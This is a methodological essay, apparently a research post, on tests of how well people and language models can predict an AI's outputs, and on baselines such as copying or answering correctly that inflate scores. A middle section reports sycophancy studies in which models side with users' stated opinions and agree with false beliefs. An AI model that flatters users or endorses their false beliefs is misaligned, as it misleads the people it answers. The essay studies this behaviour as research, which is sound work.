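Hong and Roth's main results compare these two figures with each other, but not with the score for answering every follow-up question correctly. The results therefore don't show whether the volunteers predicted GPT-4 better than a well-informed person would have by simply taking the quiz.

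Scores varied widely with the kind of question. When the researchers added one or two supporting facts to a question, volunteers predicted 76% of the answers even without an explanation. Such facts should make the question easier for both people and GPT-4, which is when the correct-answer strategy works best. The volunteers could also see GPT-4's answer to the original question, so some may have repeated it. Other questions changed a fact about the world, such as whether the president would visit Berlin if France had a president instead of a king. Ordinary knowledge helps less with these, and volunteers predicted only 36% of the answers.

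Participants have to use some of their own knowledge, because explanations leave things out. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of an AI whose explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks. Participants then predict whether the AI will say that pigs can use chopsticks. A participant who knows that pigs are omnivores, which the explanation doesn't mention, will predict yes. If the AI does not class pigs as omnivores, it may answer no without contradicting its explanation, and the participant's prediction will be marked wrong.

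*Do Models Explain Themselves?* recommends that participants follow the explanation wherever it applies and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps, because checking what the AI knows about each new question would take too long. The score therefore partly reflects the participants' knowledge. When a participant and the AI both know a fact that the explanation leaves out, the explanation gets credit for a prediction that also depended on the participant knowing that fact.

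### Language models that do the task themselves

Language models used as participants already have a great deal of knowledge. In Poché and colleagues' study, the tested classifier was right on half of the items, so predicting the correct category every time would have scored 50%. Some language models scored above 70% without seeing any of the classifier's outputs. Even if they matched all of its right answers, they must also have matched more than 40% of its wrong ones, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. They had no way to learn about those mistakes, so they probably made many of the same ones themselves.

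On film reviews, where they almost always chose the correct label, they can have matched the classifier on only about half of the items.

Other results suggest that these models were mostly sorting the texts themselves. In one test, they had to predict whether the classifier would label a short biography as that of a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. One explanation method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the dentist label. The models averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling them explicitly to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

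Poché and colleagues found that explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the models could rely less on their own ability to sort the texts. The researchers do not conclude that the models failed to use the explanations. They tested only fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, and larger models might make better use of what they read about a classifier.

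### Is it reasonable to assume that the AI is right?

One could argue that predicting the correct answer is a legitimate strategy, because it relies on a belief about the AI that can be true or false. If an AI is right 98 times in 100, it is sensible to expect correct answers, and someone who does will rarely be surprised. But if an AI gets only 40% of yes/no questions right, someone who knows all the answers and always predicts the correct one will score 40%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

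But this belief fits any pattern of errors. Suppose two AIs each answer 78 of the same 100 yes/no questions correctly and have no mistakes in common, so they give different answers to 44 of the questions. A person who knows all the right answers makes the same 100 predictions for both AIs, scores 78 each time, and misses all 22 mistakes of each. Someone deciding which of an AI's answers to double-check needs to know where those mistakes are. And if the test is meant to measure whether an explanation taught people how the AI decides, they should get no credit for predictions they could have made before reading it.

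Correctly predicting one of the AI's errors is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. The participant who made 10 mistakes and scored 88 predicted 10 of the AI's 22 errors by getting the same questions wrong.

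## Repeating an answer that the test item already suggests

In counterfactual simulation, a participant who uses the copying strategy predicts that the AI will give the same answer to the edited question as it gave to the original. In other tests, the participant bases the prediction on the wording of the input. For example, a film review that contains the word "dreadful" suggests the label "negative". If a user tells a chatbot that taxes are too high and then asks for its view, the obvious guess is that the chatbot will agree.

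Someone who copies doesn't need to know the right answer, or even to understand the question.

### The score for repeating the AI's first answer

Suppose that a researcher edits 100 yes/no questions, and that the AI gives the same answer as before to 80 of them and changes its answer to the other 20. A participant who repeats the first answer every time scores exactly 80. In general:

copying score = items on which the AI keeps its answer ÷ all items

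Nothing else affects the score from copying, including the number of possible answers. Suppose the AI says yes to 50 of the 100 edited questions and answers 60 correctly. Always predicting yes would then score 50 and always predicting the correct answer would score 60, but copying would still score 80.

Small edits often leave the answer unchanged, so copying the original answer works best in tests that change only a word or two, unless the researcher samples the edits so that half of them change the output. It works worst when the follow-up is a new question rather than an edit. In their later study, Hong and Roth paired each question with a different one about the same passage and let the AI answer in its own words. Copying could rarely succeed, except when the passage contained neither answer and the AI declined both times.

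Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, used a test in which copying means answering "no change" every time. Participants saw a photograph, a classifier's verdict on whether it showed a train or bus, and the same photograph with a large area blurred. They had to predict whether the verdict would change. People who received no explanations were right 56.9% of the time, with a margin of error of 11.5 points, and 83.3% of them wrote that negative verdicts stayed the same after blurring. (The figures fit a group of six people answering 12 questions each.)

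Half of the photographs contained no train or bus. If the classifier's verdict on those was always negative and never changed, a participant could have answered "no change" for them, guessed at random on the rest and scored about 75%. Either the participants didn't apply the pattern they described, or it was weaker in the test than they thought. The results table doesn't include a score for always answering "no change", so readers can't tell whether participants did better than that strategy.

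### Seven kinds of edited question

Hong and Roth compared several ways of editing a question, and their results show how much the copying score depends on the method. They used StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 short yes/no questions that take some unstated reasoning to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The test with volunteers used 50 of these questions, each with seven follow-ups.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 to write one follow-up question each, whose answer someone could confidently guess from the AI's first answer. The other four follow-ups came from more controlled edits, which changed a quantifier or similar word, replaced a key term with a synonym or broader term, added one or two supporting facts, or reversed an assumption behind the question. The 28 volunteers, all university students, predicted GPT-4's answers, then predicted them again after reading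 its explanation of the original answer. They made 100 predictions about each kind of follow-up in each phase.

An appendix gives the share of follow-ups on which the AI's answer changed. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the copying score.

| Kind of follow-up | Score for copying | People, before explanation | People, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed quantifier | 60.3% | 82% | 84% |
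| Replaced key term | 59.9% | 76% | 80% |
| Added facts | 65.1% | 76% | 82% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 48.3% | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 47.5% | 46% | 47% |
| Reversed assumption | 46.6% | 36% | 40% |
| Average | 54.0% | 61.4% | 63.4% |

(The last column actually averages 63.6%, slightly more than the reported total.)

People did best on the three kinds of follow-up where the AI most often kept its answer, as one would expect if many of them were copying. But they scored 11 to 22 points higher on those three than copying would, so copying alone can't explain their scores unless the AI kept its answer more often on the volunteers' questions than the table suggests. That is possible, because the copying scores come from the full question sets, not the 50 questions the volunteers saw. The appendix also gives only one figure per kind, although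 the study covered three AIs, and GPT-4 may have changed its answers less often than the others. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap for changed quantifiers, because the copying score on 50 randomly chosen questions would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The volunteers may also have used the correct-answer strategy.

GPT-4 wrote the questions with a reversed assumption. Its instructions were to add a condition that would reverse the original answer. In one example, the original question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the AI answers no. The follow-up asks whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. Most readers would probably expect a yes. Across the full set, the AI changed its answer only 53.4% of the time, so always predicting a change would have scored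 53.4%, and always copying the original answer would have scored 46.6%.

The volunteers scored 36%, lower than either rule. They may have repeated answers that the AI then changed, or expected too much change, as some other predictors do. Hong and Roth don't report how often the volunteers repeated the first answer, so we can't tell which of these mistakes explains the score.

### The reasons participants gave

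The volunteers' written reasons show that at least some of them copied the AI's first answer. According to Hong and Roth, volunteers who had not yet seen an explanation often did this. When the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase of the original question, many predicted that the AI would answer the same way, and they were usually right, so an explanation could add little. One volunteer, asked about harbour seals at the National Zoo in Washington, wrote only that the explanation further supported the answer.

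Volunteers seemed less inclined to copy the suggested answer when the follow-up changed an important condition. One volunteer noted that the AI's explanation depended on all conditions being right and that the follow-up changed them, and wasn't sure whether the AI would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737. In another case, an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led a volunteer to abandon a correct first guess and conclude that the AI would judge police officers to be in danger.

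These are selected cases, so they don't show how common copying was. The instructions may also have encouraged it. The first "typical pattern" in them was that the same conditions lead to the same answer, and it came with a sample reason that participants could adapt. The explanations ended by restating the AI's original answer, so participants saw that answer twice in the second phase.

### How much the explanations helped people

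Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. People's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. It rose for five of the seven kinds of follow-up, stayed the same for one and fell for another. One of the five increases was a single prediction. In the results section, they describe the human gains more cautiously, as modest and uneven.

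The paper gives no margin of error or significance test for this gain, and the human data are compatible with either a small benefit or none. Volunteers predicted the same answers twice, so the uncertainty depends on how many predictions switched between right and wrong, which the paper doesn't report. The net gain of 14 would just pass the usual 5% test if 32 predictions became right and 18 became wrong, but it could easily be chance if 57 became right and 43 became wrong. Each person also made about 25 predictions per phase, and these tend to share that person's strengths and mistakes, which adds to the uncertainty.

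With explanations, people's confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but their accuracy did not improve much. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, since no group repeated the test without explanations.

The reported gains were far larger when language models took the volunteers' role. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker of two judges, improved by about 30 points when predicting GPT-4. Unlike the volunteers, the judges could decline to guess, and the researchers counted every refusal as an error. On questions with a reversed assumption, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 64.5% when it read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. But the share of questions it answered also rose, from 40.6% to 76.4%, and its accuracy on those it answered barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.4%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining,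 its gain would have been about 13 points instead of 31. The explanations probably helped it, but counting refusals as errors more than doubled the apparent benefit.

### Measuring repetition

Hong and Roth also measured how often the judges copied:

repetition rate = predictions that match the AI's first answer ÷ all predictions

They calculated this rate with and without explanations and reported the difference, then did the same for only the items on which the AI's first answer was wrong. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, when the judges read GPT-4's explanations. The averages give equal weight to each kind of follow-up and to both kinds of explanation in the study (step-by-step reasoning and a justification written after the answer).

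| Items | GPT-3.5-turbo as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All follow-ups | −5.9 | −6.8 |
| AI's first answer wrong, all follow-ups | −13.2 | −14.6 |
| AI's first answer wrong, follow-up freely written by a language model | −25 | −25 |
| AI's first answer wrong, one of the four controlled edits | −4.5 | −6.7 |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations reduce copying, especially when the first answer was wrong. The overall decrease is fairly consistent, but the larger effect on wrong answers appears only with the freely written follow-ups and depends on which AI wrote the explanation. When GPT-4.1 read explanations by Llama-3.3, it repeated wrong first answers more often in 7 of 14 comparisons.

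A lower repetition rate doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. If the AI keeps 80 of its 100 answers, a judge that repeats exactly those 80 and reverses the rest scores 100. A judge that instead repeats the 20 answers that changed and 60 of those that didn't has the same repetition rate but scores only 60. The ideal rate is the share of answers the AI keeps. The study reports only changes in the judges' rates, so readers can't tell whether the rates moved towards that share or past it.

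Hong and Roth consider it desirable for a judge to abandon the AI's first answer when that answer was wrong. This would make sense if the judge's task were to answer correctly rather than to predict the AI. An AI that gets a question wrong because of a false belief may well give the same wrong answer to a near-paraphrase, and the judge should then repeat that answer.

### Opinions that a chatbot may echo

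A participant can also copy an answer from the test item itself when the AI has not given an earlier answer. Suppose 40 of 100 film reviews contain an obvious word such as "superb" or "dreadful", and the AI's label matches that word in 38 of them. Someone who follows the word in those 40 reviews and tosses a coin for the other 60 will predict 68 labels correctly on average. They would probably do about as well with any competent classifier, because the obvious word usually matches the correct label too.

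When the cue is a user's opinion, the suggested answer may be wrong, or the question may have no correct answer. Language models often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy with questions about philosophy, politics and language research. In each prompt, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The final versions of three small open models sided with the user in 91.7% (SmolLM3) or 93.5% (OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) of their clear answers.

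These rates are also copying baselines. A participant who always predicted that OLMo 3 would side with the user would score 93.5% without knowing anything about its views on philosophy. The baseline applies only to the version tested, since an earlier version, from before the last two stages of training, sided with the user 79.6% of the time.

Always predicting the same option would not work nearly as well. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses questions of the same type, and in its 300 political questions the option matching the user's view is A 149 times and B 151 times. If a model always sided with the user, copying would score 100%, while always predicting A would score just under 50%. A majority baseline would therefore miss this strategy entirely. (The paper reports how often models do *not* choose the user's view, so the copying baseline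 is 100% minus the published rate.)

Copying a user's opinion can also give the opposite prediction from the correct-answer strategy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a user's false belief 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. On those items, a participant who predicted agreement would average 63.7%, while one who predicted the correct answer would average at most 36.3%.

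### When the chatbot doesn't agree

The copying baseline is lower if the AI can decline to take a position. Yang and colleagues dropped unclear answers, so their figures apply only to tests that also drop them. If a model agreed with the user in 93.5% of its clear answers but gave no clear answer to a fifth of the questions, copying the user's view would score about 75% across all the questions.

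On some subjects, refusals are much more common. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that five of six chatbots refused to take a position on abortion in 76% to 100% of their answers. Someone who expected these five to repeat the user's view would be right at most 24% of the time. Always predicting a refusal, which is the majority strategy, would be right at least 76% of the time. The sixth system, GPT, refused only 7% of the time, but its answers to strongly conservative users were split between liberal, neutral and conservative positions.

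In free-form conversation, agreement can also be partial. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes replies that find some merit in a user's opinion even when the model disagrees with that opinion if asked to judge it independently. Researchers who use such replies in an output-prediction test must decide whether partial agreement counts as a match, and the copying baseline depends on that decision.

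Small differences in phrasing can change the baseline. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and required a yes or no answer. Parikh asked each model about both options, so a preference for one option over the other could not affect the average.

| What the user writes | Models answer yes |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
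| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | about 72% |

A participant who always expects agreement scores 72% when the user announces a decision, but only 41% when the user asks for confirmation with "right?". For Claude Opus 4.6, replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raises this strategy's score from 28% to 90%. These percentages are unlikely to carry over to ordinary conversations because they come from low-stakes questions with forced answers, where a model could decline only by saying no.

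Parikh's results also show that an opinion's effect differs from the copying baseline. Announcing a decision raised the rate of yes answers by 24 points over the neutral question, to 72%. The copying baseline is the full 72%, because a participant who copies the announced decision gets credit for every yes, including those the model would have given anyway.

### Two answers to copy

Some test items suggest two conflicting answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* describes a test in which the edited question may add or remove a hint, or change what the user says about the question. If the AI answered no to the original question and the user favours yes in the edited one, the participant could copy either answer.

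Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models in a similar situation. Each model judged whether an action in a short story was wrong or acceptable, and then the user stated the opposite view and asked for a final verdict. In an otherwise identical conversation used for comparison, the user stated no view. The user's opinion had almost no effect on Claude Opus 5, but it made GPT-5 mini 38.1 percentage points more likely to reverse its verdict. GPT-5 mini therefore adopted the user's view at least 38.1% of the time, so a predictor that always repeated the model's first verdict would score at most 61.9%.

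The opinion mattered most when the model was already undecided. Huang and Zhang had first asked each model about every story 21 times. For Claude Sonnet 5, an opposing opinion increased reversals by 17.5 percentage points on stories where all 21 verdicts had agreed, and by 91.7 points on ten stories where they were divided. Across all 240 stories, the increase was 25.5 points, so someone who always predicted that the model would repeat its earlier verdict would score at most 74.5%.

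Someone who knew which ten stories divided Sonnet 5 could predict that it would side with the user on those and repeat the earlier verdict on the other 230. This would score at least 3.5 points more than predicting the earlier verdict every time. The extra points would come from knowing where this model is unsure, which neither the earlier verdict nor the user's opinion reveals.

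## Choosing test items on which simple strategies fail

Researchers can choose test items that remove much of the advantage of a simple strategy. If the AI is wrong on half of the items, someone who always predicts the correct answer will predict the AI's answer correctly only half the time. A balanced item set is one in which the researcher has made certain kinds of items equally common.

In the 100-question example, the AI gave 54 correct yeses, 16 wrong yeses, 24 correct noes and 6 wrong noes. A researcher who wants 25 of each has to start with more questions, because wrong noes are rare. If the AI keeps answering in the same proportions, about 417 questions will produce 25 wrong noes, along with 225 correct yeses, 67 wrong yeses and 100 correct noes. The researcher keeps all the wrong noes, draws 25 at random from each of the other groups and discards the remaining 317 questions.

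In the new set, the AI says yes 50 times and is right 50 times. Always predicting yes now scores 50 instead of 70, and always predicting the correct answer scores 50 instead of 78, so neither strategy does better than tossing a coin.

Balancing also separates the two participants who scored 75 on the original questions. At the same rates as before, the woman who gave her own answers to the questions would match about 48 of the AI's 50 right answers and none of its wrong ones, for a score of 48. The man who had studied the AI would match about 38 right answers and 36 wrong ones, for a score of 74.

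### Balancing one property at a time

Many studies balance only one property of their items. The table shows how the two strategies score when a researcher draws 100 questions from the same large pool in different ways.

| How the researcher chooses the questions | Always saying yes | Always giving the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70 | 78 |
| The right answer is yes for half and no for half | 65 | 75 |
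| The AI says yes to half and no to half | 50 | 79 |
| The AI is right on half and wrong on half | 71 | 50 |
| 25 correct yeses, 25 wrong yeses, 25 correct noes, 25 wrong noes | 50 | 50 |

Balancing by the right answer is common because many datasets are already balanced that way. Exactly half of the hotel reviews that Arora and colleagues used were genuine. If the AI is accurate, its outputs are nearly balanced too. A classifier that is right 87.8% of the time on such a set can give either label to at most 62.2% of the reviews. But someone who knows the right labels can still predict its outputs 87.8% of the time by giving the right label. Arora and colleagues avoided that problem only because few people can spot a fake review.

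Balancing the test items by the AI's output reduces the majority strategy to chance but doesn't lower the correct-answer strategy's score. In the example, that score rises by a point, because this AI is right slightly more often when it says no. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes a similar precaution. Two of its three question types had equal numbers of true and false answers, so that participants would not come to expect one answer. The researchers did not balance the third type, in which participants simulated the system, and argued that high accuracy there ruled out random guessing. High accuracy does rule that out, but participants could still have used other strategies that score well.

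If a researcher balances the test items only by whether the AI is right, the strategy of always predicting the correct answer falls to 50%. Always guessing "right" in a failure-prediction test also falls to 50%, but someone who always says "yes" still scores 71%.

Counterfactual tests also need a balance between edits that change the AI's output and edits that don't. If half of the edits change it, copying the first answer scores 50%. On yes/no questions, this balance can also hold the majority strategy to 50%, provided that the edits reverse half of the yeses and half of the nos. Suppose the AI first said yes to 70 questions and no to 30. If the researcher picks edits that reverse half of each group, the AI now says yes to 35 of the first group and 15 of the second, which is half of the 100 questions. If all 50 reversals are instead among the 70 yeses, the AI ends up saying no 80 times,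 and always predicting no scores 80%.

In either version, a participant can still answer the edited question and predict that the AI will give the same answer. An edit may change the right answer, and a competent AI will often change its answer to match. To make this correct-answer strategy fail, the researcher must also find the right answer to every edited question and balance the items by whether the AI gets it right.

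### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal combined several of these precautions in the study that later researchers most often cite for the design. Because some explanations involved probabilities, all 32 students they tested had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten of the students took a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. After exclusions, the researchers had 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

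Hase and Bansal asked students to predict the outputs of two AIs. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and was right 80.93% of the time. The other used records of individuals to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83.49% of the time. On randomly chosen items, a student who knew every right label and always predicted that the AI would give it would have scored about 81% on the first AI and 83% on the second. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct positives, wrong positives, correct negatives and wrong negatives, which lowered that score to 50%. They used a screening test to check that the students understood this.

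For the counterfactual tests, the researchers generated 10,000 altered versions of each input. In the reviews, they replaced up to about five words with related ones, and in the records they changed one to three entries. They then picked one at random from the versions that gave the required result, so that each input had a 50% chance of keeping its original prediction. Students saw the original input, its true label, the AI's prediction and the altered version.

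Students made predictions on the same items before and after they saw explanations, and all students working with the same kind of data got the same items. Differences in item difficulty therefore could not make an explanation look better than it was.

Hase and Bansal estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the students and from the items in each condition, and recalculating the change in accuracy each time. The spread of these recalculated changes shows how much the change might vary with other students and other items. Treating the 2,166 responses as independent observations would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

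The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the words or facts that most influenced a decision, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely.
- A prototype is a similar known case. For this method, the researchers trained separate networks that decide by similarity to stored cases.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small changes that would reverse the output.
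- The composite combines all four.

The next table shows starting accuracy and the change after explanations, in percentage points. It splits the same responses two ways, by kind of data and by kind of test.

| | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
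| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two gains were statistically significant at the 5% level. LIME on tables had a margin of error of 8.83 points, so its benefit could plausibly be as small as 2 points or as large as 20. Prototypes in counterfactual tests had a margin of 8.55 points. These two results are also less secure than they look, because the table contains 20 comparisons and, on average, one would pass the 5% test even if no explanation had any effect. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide margins, and note that other methods may help by amounts too small for their study to detect.

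Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, which they treat as the only difference between the rounds, but the students also had more practice by then. In the forward tests, four of the five changes were close to zero or negative, so practice probably had little effect there. In the counterfactual tests, all five changes were positive, averaging about 6 points. Explanations may help more when they appear next to the item, as Hase and Bansal suggest, or some students may have improved because they considered the same edit twice. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition.

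The choice of items can also determine whether explanations appear to help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations by two language models, before they were trained to explain themselves, did not help any of five other models predict the two models' behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), self-explanations helped for every model the researchers evaluated. Both studies tested predictions about altered inputs, and the researchers who found no benefit suspect that different tasks may explain the disagreement.

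### Forced answers and the option to skip

Hase and Bansal required participants to make a prediction for every item. If participants are allowed to skip items, they can raise their accuracy by answering only the easy ones, and an explanation that applies to very few inputs can look better than one that applies to many.

Suppose explanation A helps with 60 of 100 items, and participants get 48 of those right. Explanation B helps with only 10 of the 100, but participants get all 10 right. On the other items, participants either toss a coin or skip.

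| Rule | Score with explanation A | Score with explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants must answer everything | 68% | 55% |
| Participants may skip, and skipped items don't count | 80% | 100% |
| Participants may skip, and skipped items count as errors | 48% | 10% |

Explanation B scores higher only when skipped items don't count. Counting them as errors creates the opposite distortion, because an explanation can then raise the score just by making participants more willing to answer, as happened with one judge in Hong and Roth's study.

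In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues let annotators abstain when GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's first answer and explanation gave no basis for predicting the next answer. Simulation precision, the study's main score, covers only the other follow-ups:

precision = correct predictions ÷ follow-ups with a prediction

On StrategyQA, the yes/no questions that Hong and Roth also used, precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9%, depending on the AI and on whether it wrote its explanation before or after answering. In a second task, the AI chose the more helpful of two replies to a post, and precision ranged from 85.2% to 93.0%. (GPT-4 made the predictions in this task, after a check showed that it agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.)

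These figures cover only the follow-ups that allowed a prediction, about 59% on StrategyQA and 79% on the second task. Tossing a coin for the rest would have lowered average accuracy from 80% to about 67% on StrategyQA, and from 89% to about 81% on the second task.

Abstention suits Chen and colleagues' question of whether an explanation creates false expectations. GPT-4, for example, explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. Asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it said no. That contradiction is evidence against the explanation, whereas a random guess about an unrelated question would only add noise. To check that precision could expose bad explanations, Chen and colleagues also made the AI justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

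A separate score, generality, addresses how widely an explanation applies by measuring how different the predictable follow-ups are from one another. But an explanation could make only two of ten follow-ups predictable and still score well if those two had little in common.

People also disagree about when an explanation lets them guess the AI's answer. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the follow-up question was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation showed how the AI would approach the question, while others thought it was irrelevant because it mentioned neither turtles nor sharks. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreement by asking whether the explanation logically implied an answer, but agreement was still only moderate. An annotator who skips doubtful cases may have higher precision than one with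 the same understanding who guesses on them.

The study had no condition without explanations and did not balance the follow-up questions by whether the AI kept its answer. The language models that wrote the StrategyQA follow-ups had seven worked examples to imitate, and in five of them the expected answer matched the original. If the questions followed that pattern, copying the original answer would have scored well.

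### Participants who make the same mistakes as the AI

On a set in which the AI is wrong half the time, the correct-answer strategy scores 50% if the participant knows all the correct answers, but it can score higher if they don't. Suppose a participant who knows nothing about the AI submits their own answers to yes/no questions. They are 95% accurate on the questions the AI gets right and 75% accurate on those it gets wrong, perhaps because the latter are harder for everyone. They therefore match 95% of the AI's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, for a score of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 60%.

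When the AI gets half of the items wrong, a participant who submits their own answers as predictions scores 50% plus half the difference between their accuracy on the items the AI got right and their accuracy on the items it got wrong. Here the difference is 20 points, so the participant scores 60%. In Hase and Bansal's forward tests, students averaged 69.71% before they saw any explanation. To reach that score by submitting their own labels, they would have to be about 39 points less accurate on the items the AI got wrong than on the items it got right.

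A difference this large is quite possible with the income records. A student and a neural network may both expect a lawyer with a doctorate to earn more than $50,000, and both will be wrong about one who earns less. The students had also studied 16 of the AI's predictions, so part of their score may reflect real knowledge of the AI. Measuring that part would require the students' own labels for the same items. The gains from explanations are more reliable, because shared mistakes raise scores both before and after participants see the explanations, unless the explanations change what participants themselves believe.

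Madsen and colleagues raise the problem that people can rely on their knowledge of the world, and researchers can make this harder by choosing an unfamiliar task. In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) used two similar Japanese characters in cursive script and told participants, who could not be expected to read them, that they were moon and sun symbols. Each test had 12 images, three from each combination of character and correct or incorrect AI output. Participants had seen an example of each character, so they could still judge by resemblance. If a badly written moon looked like a sun to both the participant and the AI, they would make the same mistake.

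Poché and colleagues recommend including extra items that the AI got wrong, and using new or difficult tasks when language models make the predictions. In their tests, balancing the items was not enough to stop the predictors from making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

Researchers can also select items based on the predictor's own answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, generated follow-up questions and kept those that the AI under test and the language model predicting it answered differently. This excludes shared mistakes as well as shared correct answers, so a predictor that submits its own answer should always fail. If there are only two options, a predictor that always reversed its own answer would always succeed. To use this strategy, it would have to know or discover how the researchers chose the items,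 which it might do if it learns from feedback on them. Each set of items is also specific to one predictor, so a different predictor would need a new set.

### What balancing costs

A balanced test makes the AI look worse than it is. The AI in the example is right 78% of the time in ordinary use but 50% of the time in the test, so accurate beliefs about its ordinary performance can lower a participant's score. If the AI is ordinarily wrong 30% of the time on a certain kind of question, a well-informed participant will predict a right answer. But balancing leaves out many more right answers than wrong ones, which multiplies the odds of an error by 78/22, or about 3.5. In the test, the AI will be wrong about 60% of the time on that kind of question, so the participant's prediction will usually fail.

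Telling participants about the balancing, as Hase and Bansal did, makes the test fairer, but it doesn't show whether they could predict the AI under ordinary conditions, where errors are rarer. At the AI's usual error rate, the participants in Xie and colleagues' study would have scored lower than someone who always answered "right". Participants who aren't told about the balancing may also underestimate the AI, which matters if they go on to use it.

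As AI systems improve, researchers have to check more items to find errors. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier made about 400 mistakes on roughly 2,100 test reviews, more than enough for a balanced set. If an AI is right 96% of the time, a researcher needs about 1,250 items to find 50 mistakes. If three-quarters of those mistakes are cases where the AI wrongly answered "yes", the researcher needs about 2,500 items to find 25 where it wrongly answered "no". Each item must also have a known correct answer.

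When errors are this rare, mistakes in the answer key become a serious problem. Suppose an AI disagrees with the key on 50 of 1,250 questions, but the key is wrong and the AI is right on 25 of those. A researcher who combines the 50 supposed errors with 50 correct answers will believe the AI is wrong on half of the set. A participant who always predicts the true answer will then match the AI on 75 of the 100 items, instead of the 50 the researcher expects.

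Selecting edits that change the output can also make test items unrealistic. Hase and Bansal concede that their altered reviews often used words that no real reviewer would choose. In one, a film "rich with human events" became "vibrant with devoid events". They defend such inputs because the AI must respond to them somehow, but skill at predicting those responses may not carry over to ordinary reviews.

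A test set that is balanced overall can still be unbalanced within each topic. If the AI says yes to 45 of 50 questions about animals and 5 of 50 about the weather, half its answers are yes, but predicting the most common answer for each topic scores 90%. The researcher could balance each topic separately, but with five topics, four kinds of answer and 25 items for each combination, the test would need 500 items.

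### Keeping the natural mix

A researcher can also keep the original mix of items and change the scoring. In the 100-question example, the researcher calculates the participant's accuracy separately on the AI's 54 correct yeses, 16 wrong yeses, 24 correct noes and 6 wrong noes, then averages the four results. Always predicting yes scores 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, which averages 50%. Always predicting the correct answer also averages 50%. Participants still see the AI's real error rate, and the researcher can report ordinary accuracy alongside the average.

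The drawback of reweighting is that a quarter of the score depends on only six questions. A coin-tosser's score has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, compared with 5 on a balanced set of 100, so the 100 reweighted questions give only as much precision as 55 balanced ones. Balancing is more efficient when participants' time is scarce and errors are easy to find, while reweighting is better when the real error rate matters. Neither method protects against participants who share the AI's mistakes.

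Reporting accuracy for each type of output, not just the average, shows which outputs people fail to predict. Yeung and colleagues used these accuracies during the test to show each participant an explanation for the type of output that participant had predicted worst. But there were only three images of each type, so a participant's accuracy on one type could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and a single lucky guess could change which explanation came next.

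Hase and Potts kept the natural mix when they tested whether a predictor could tell that a hint had influenced an AI's answer. The hints included a user's opinion and a fake answer key. On average, the ones they used in training changed 35% of one model's answers to a set of exam questions, so always predicting "no influence" would score 65% there. Hase and Potts instead report the geometric mean of two rates:

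G-mean = √(share of influenced answers recognised × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

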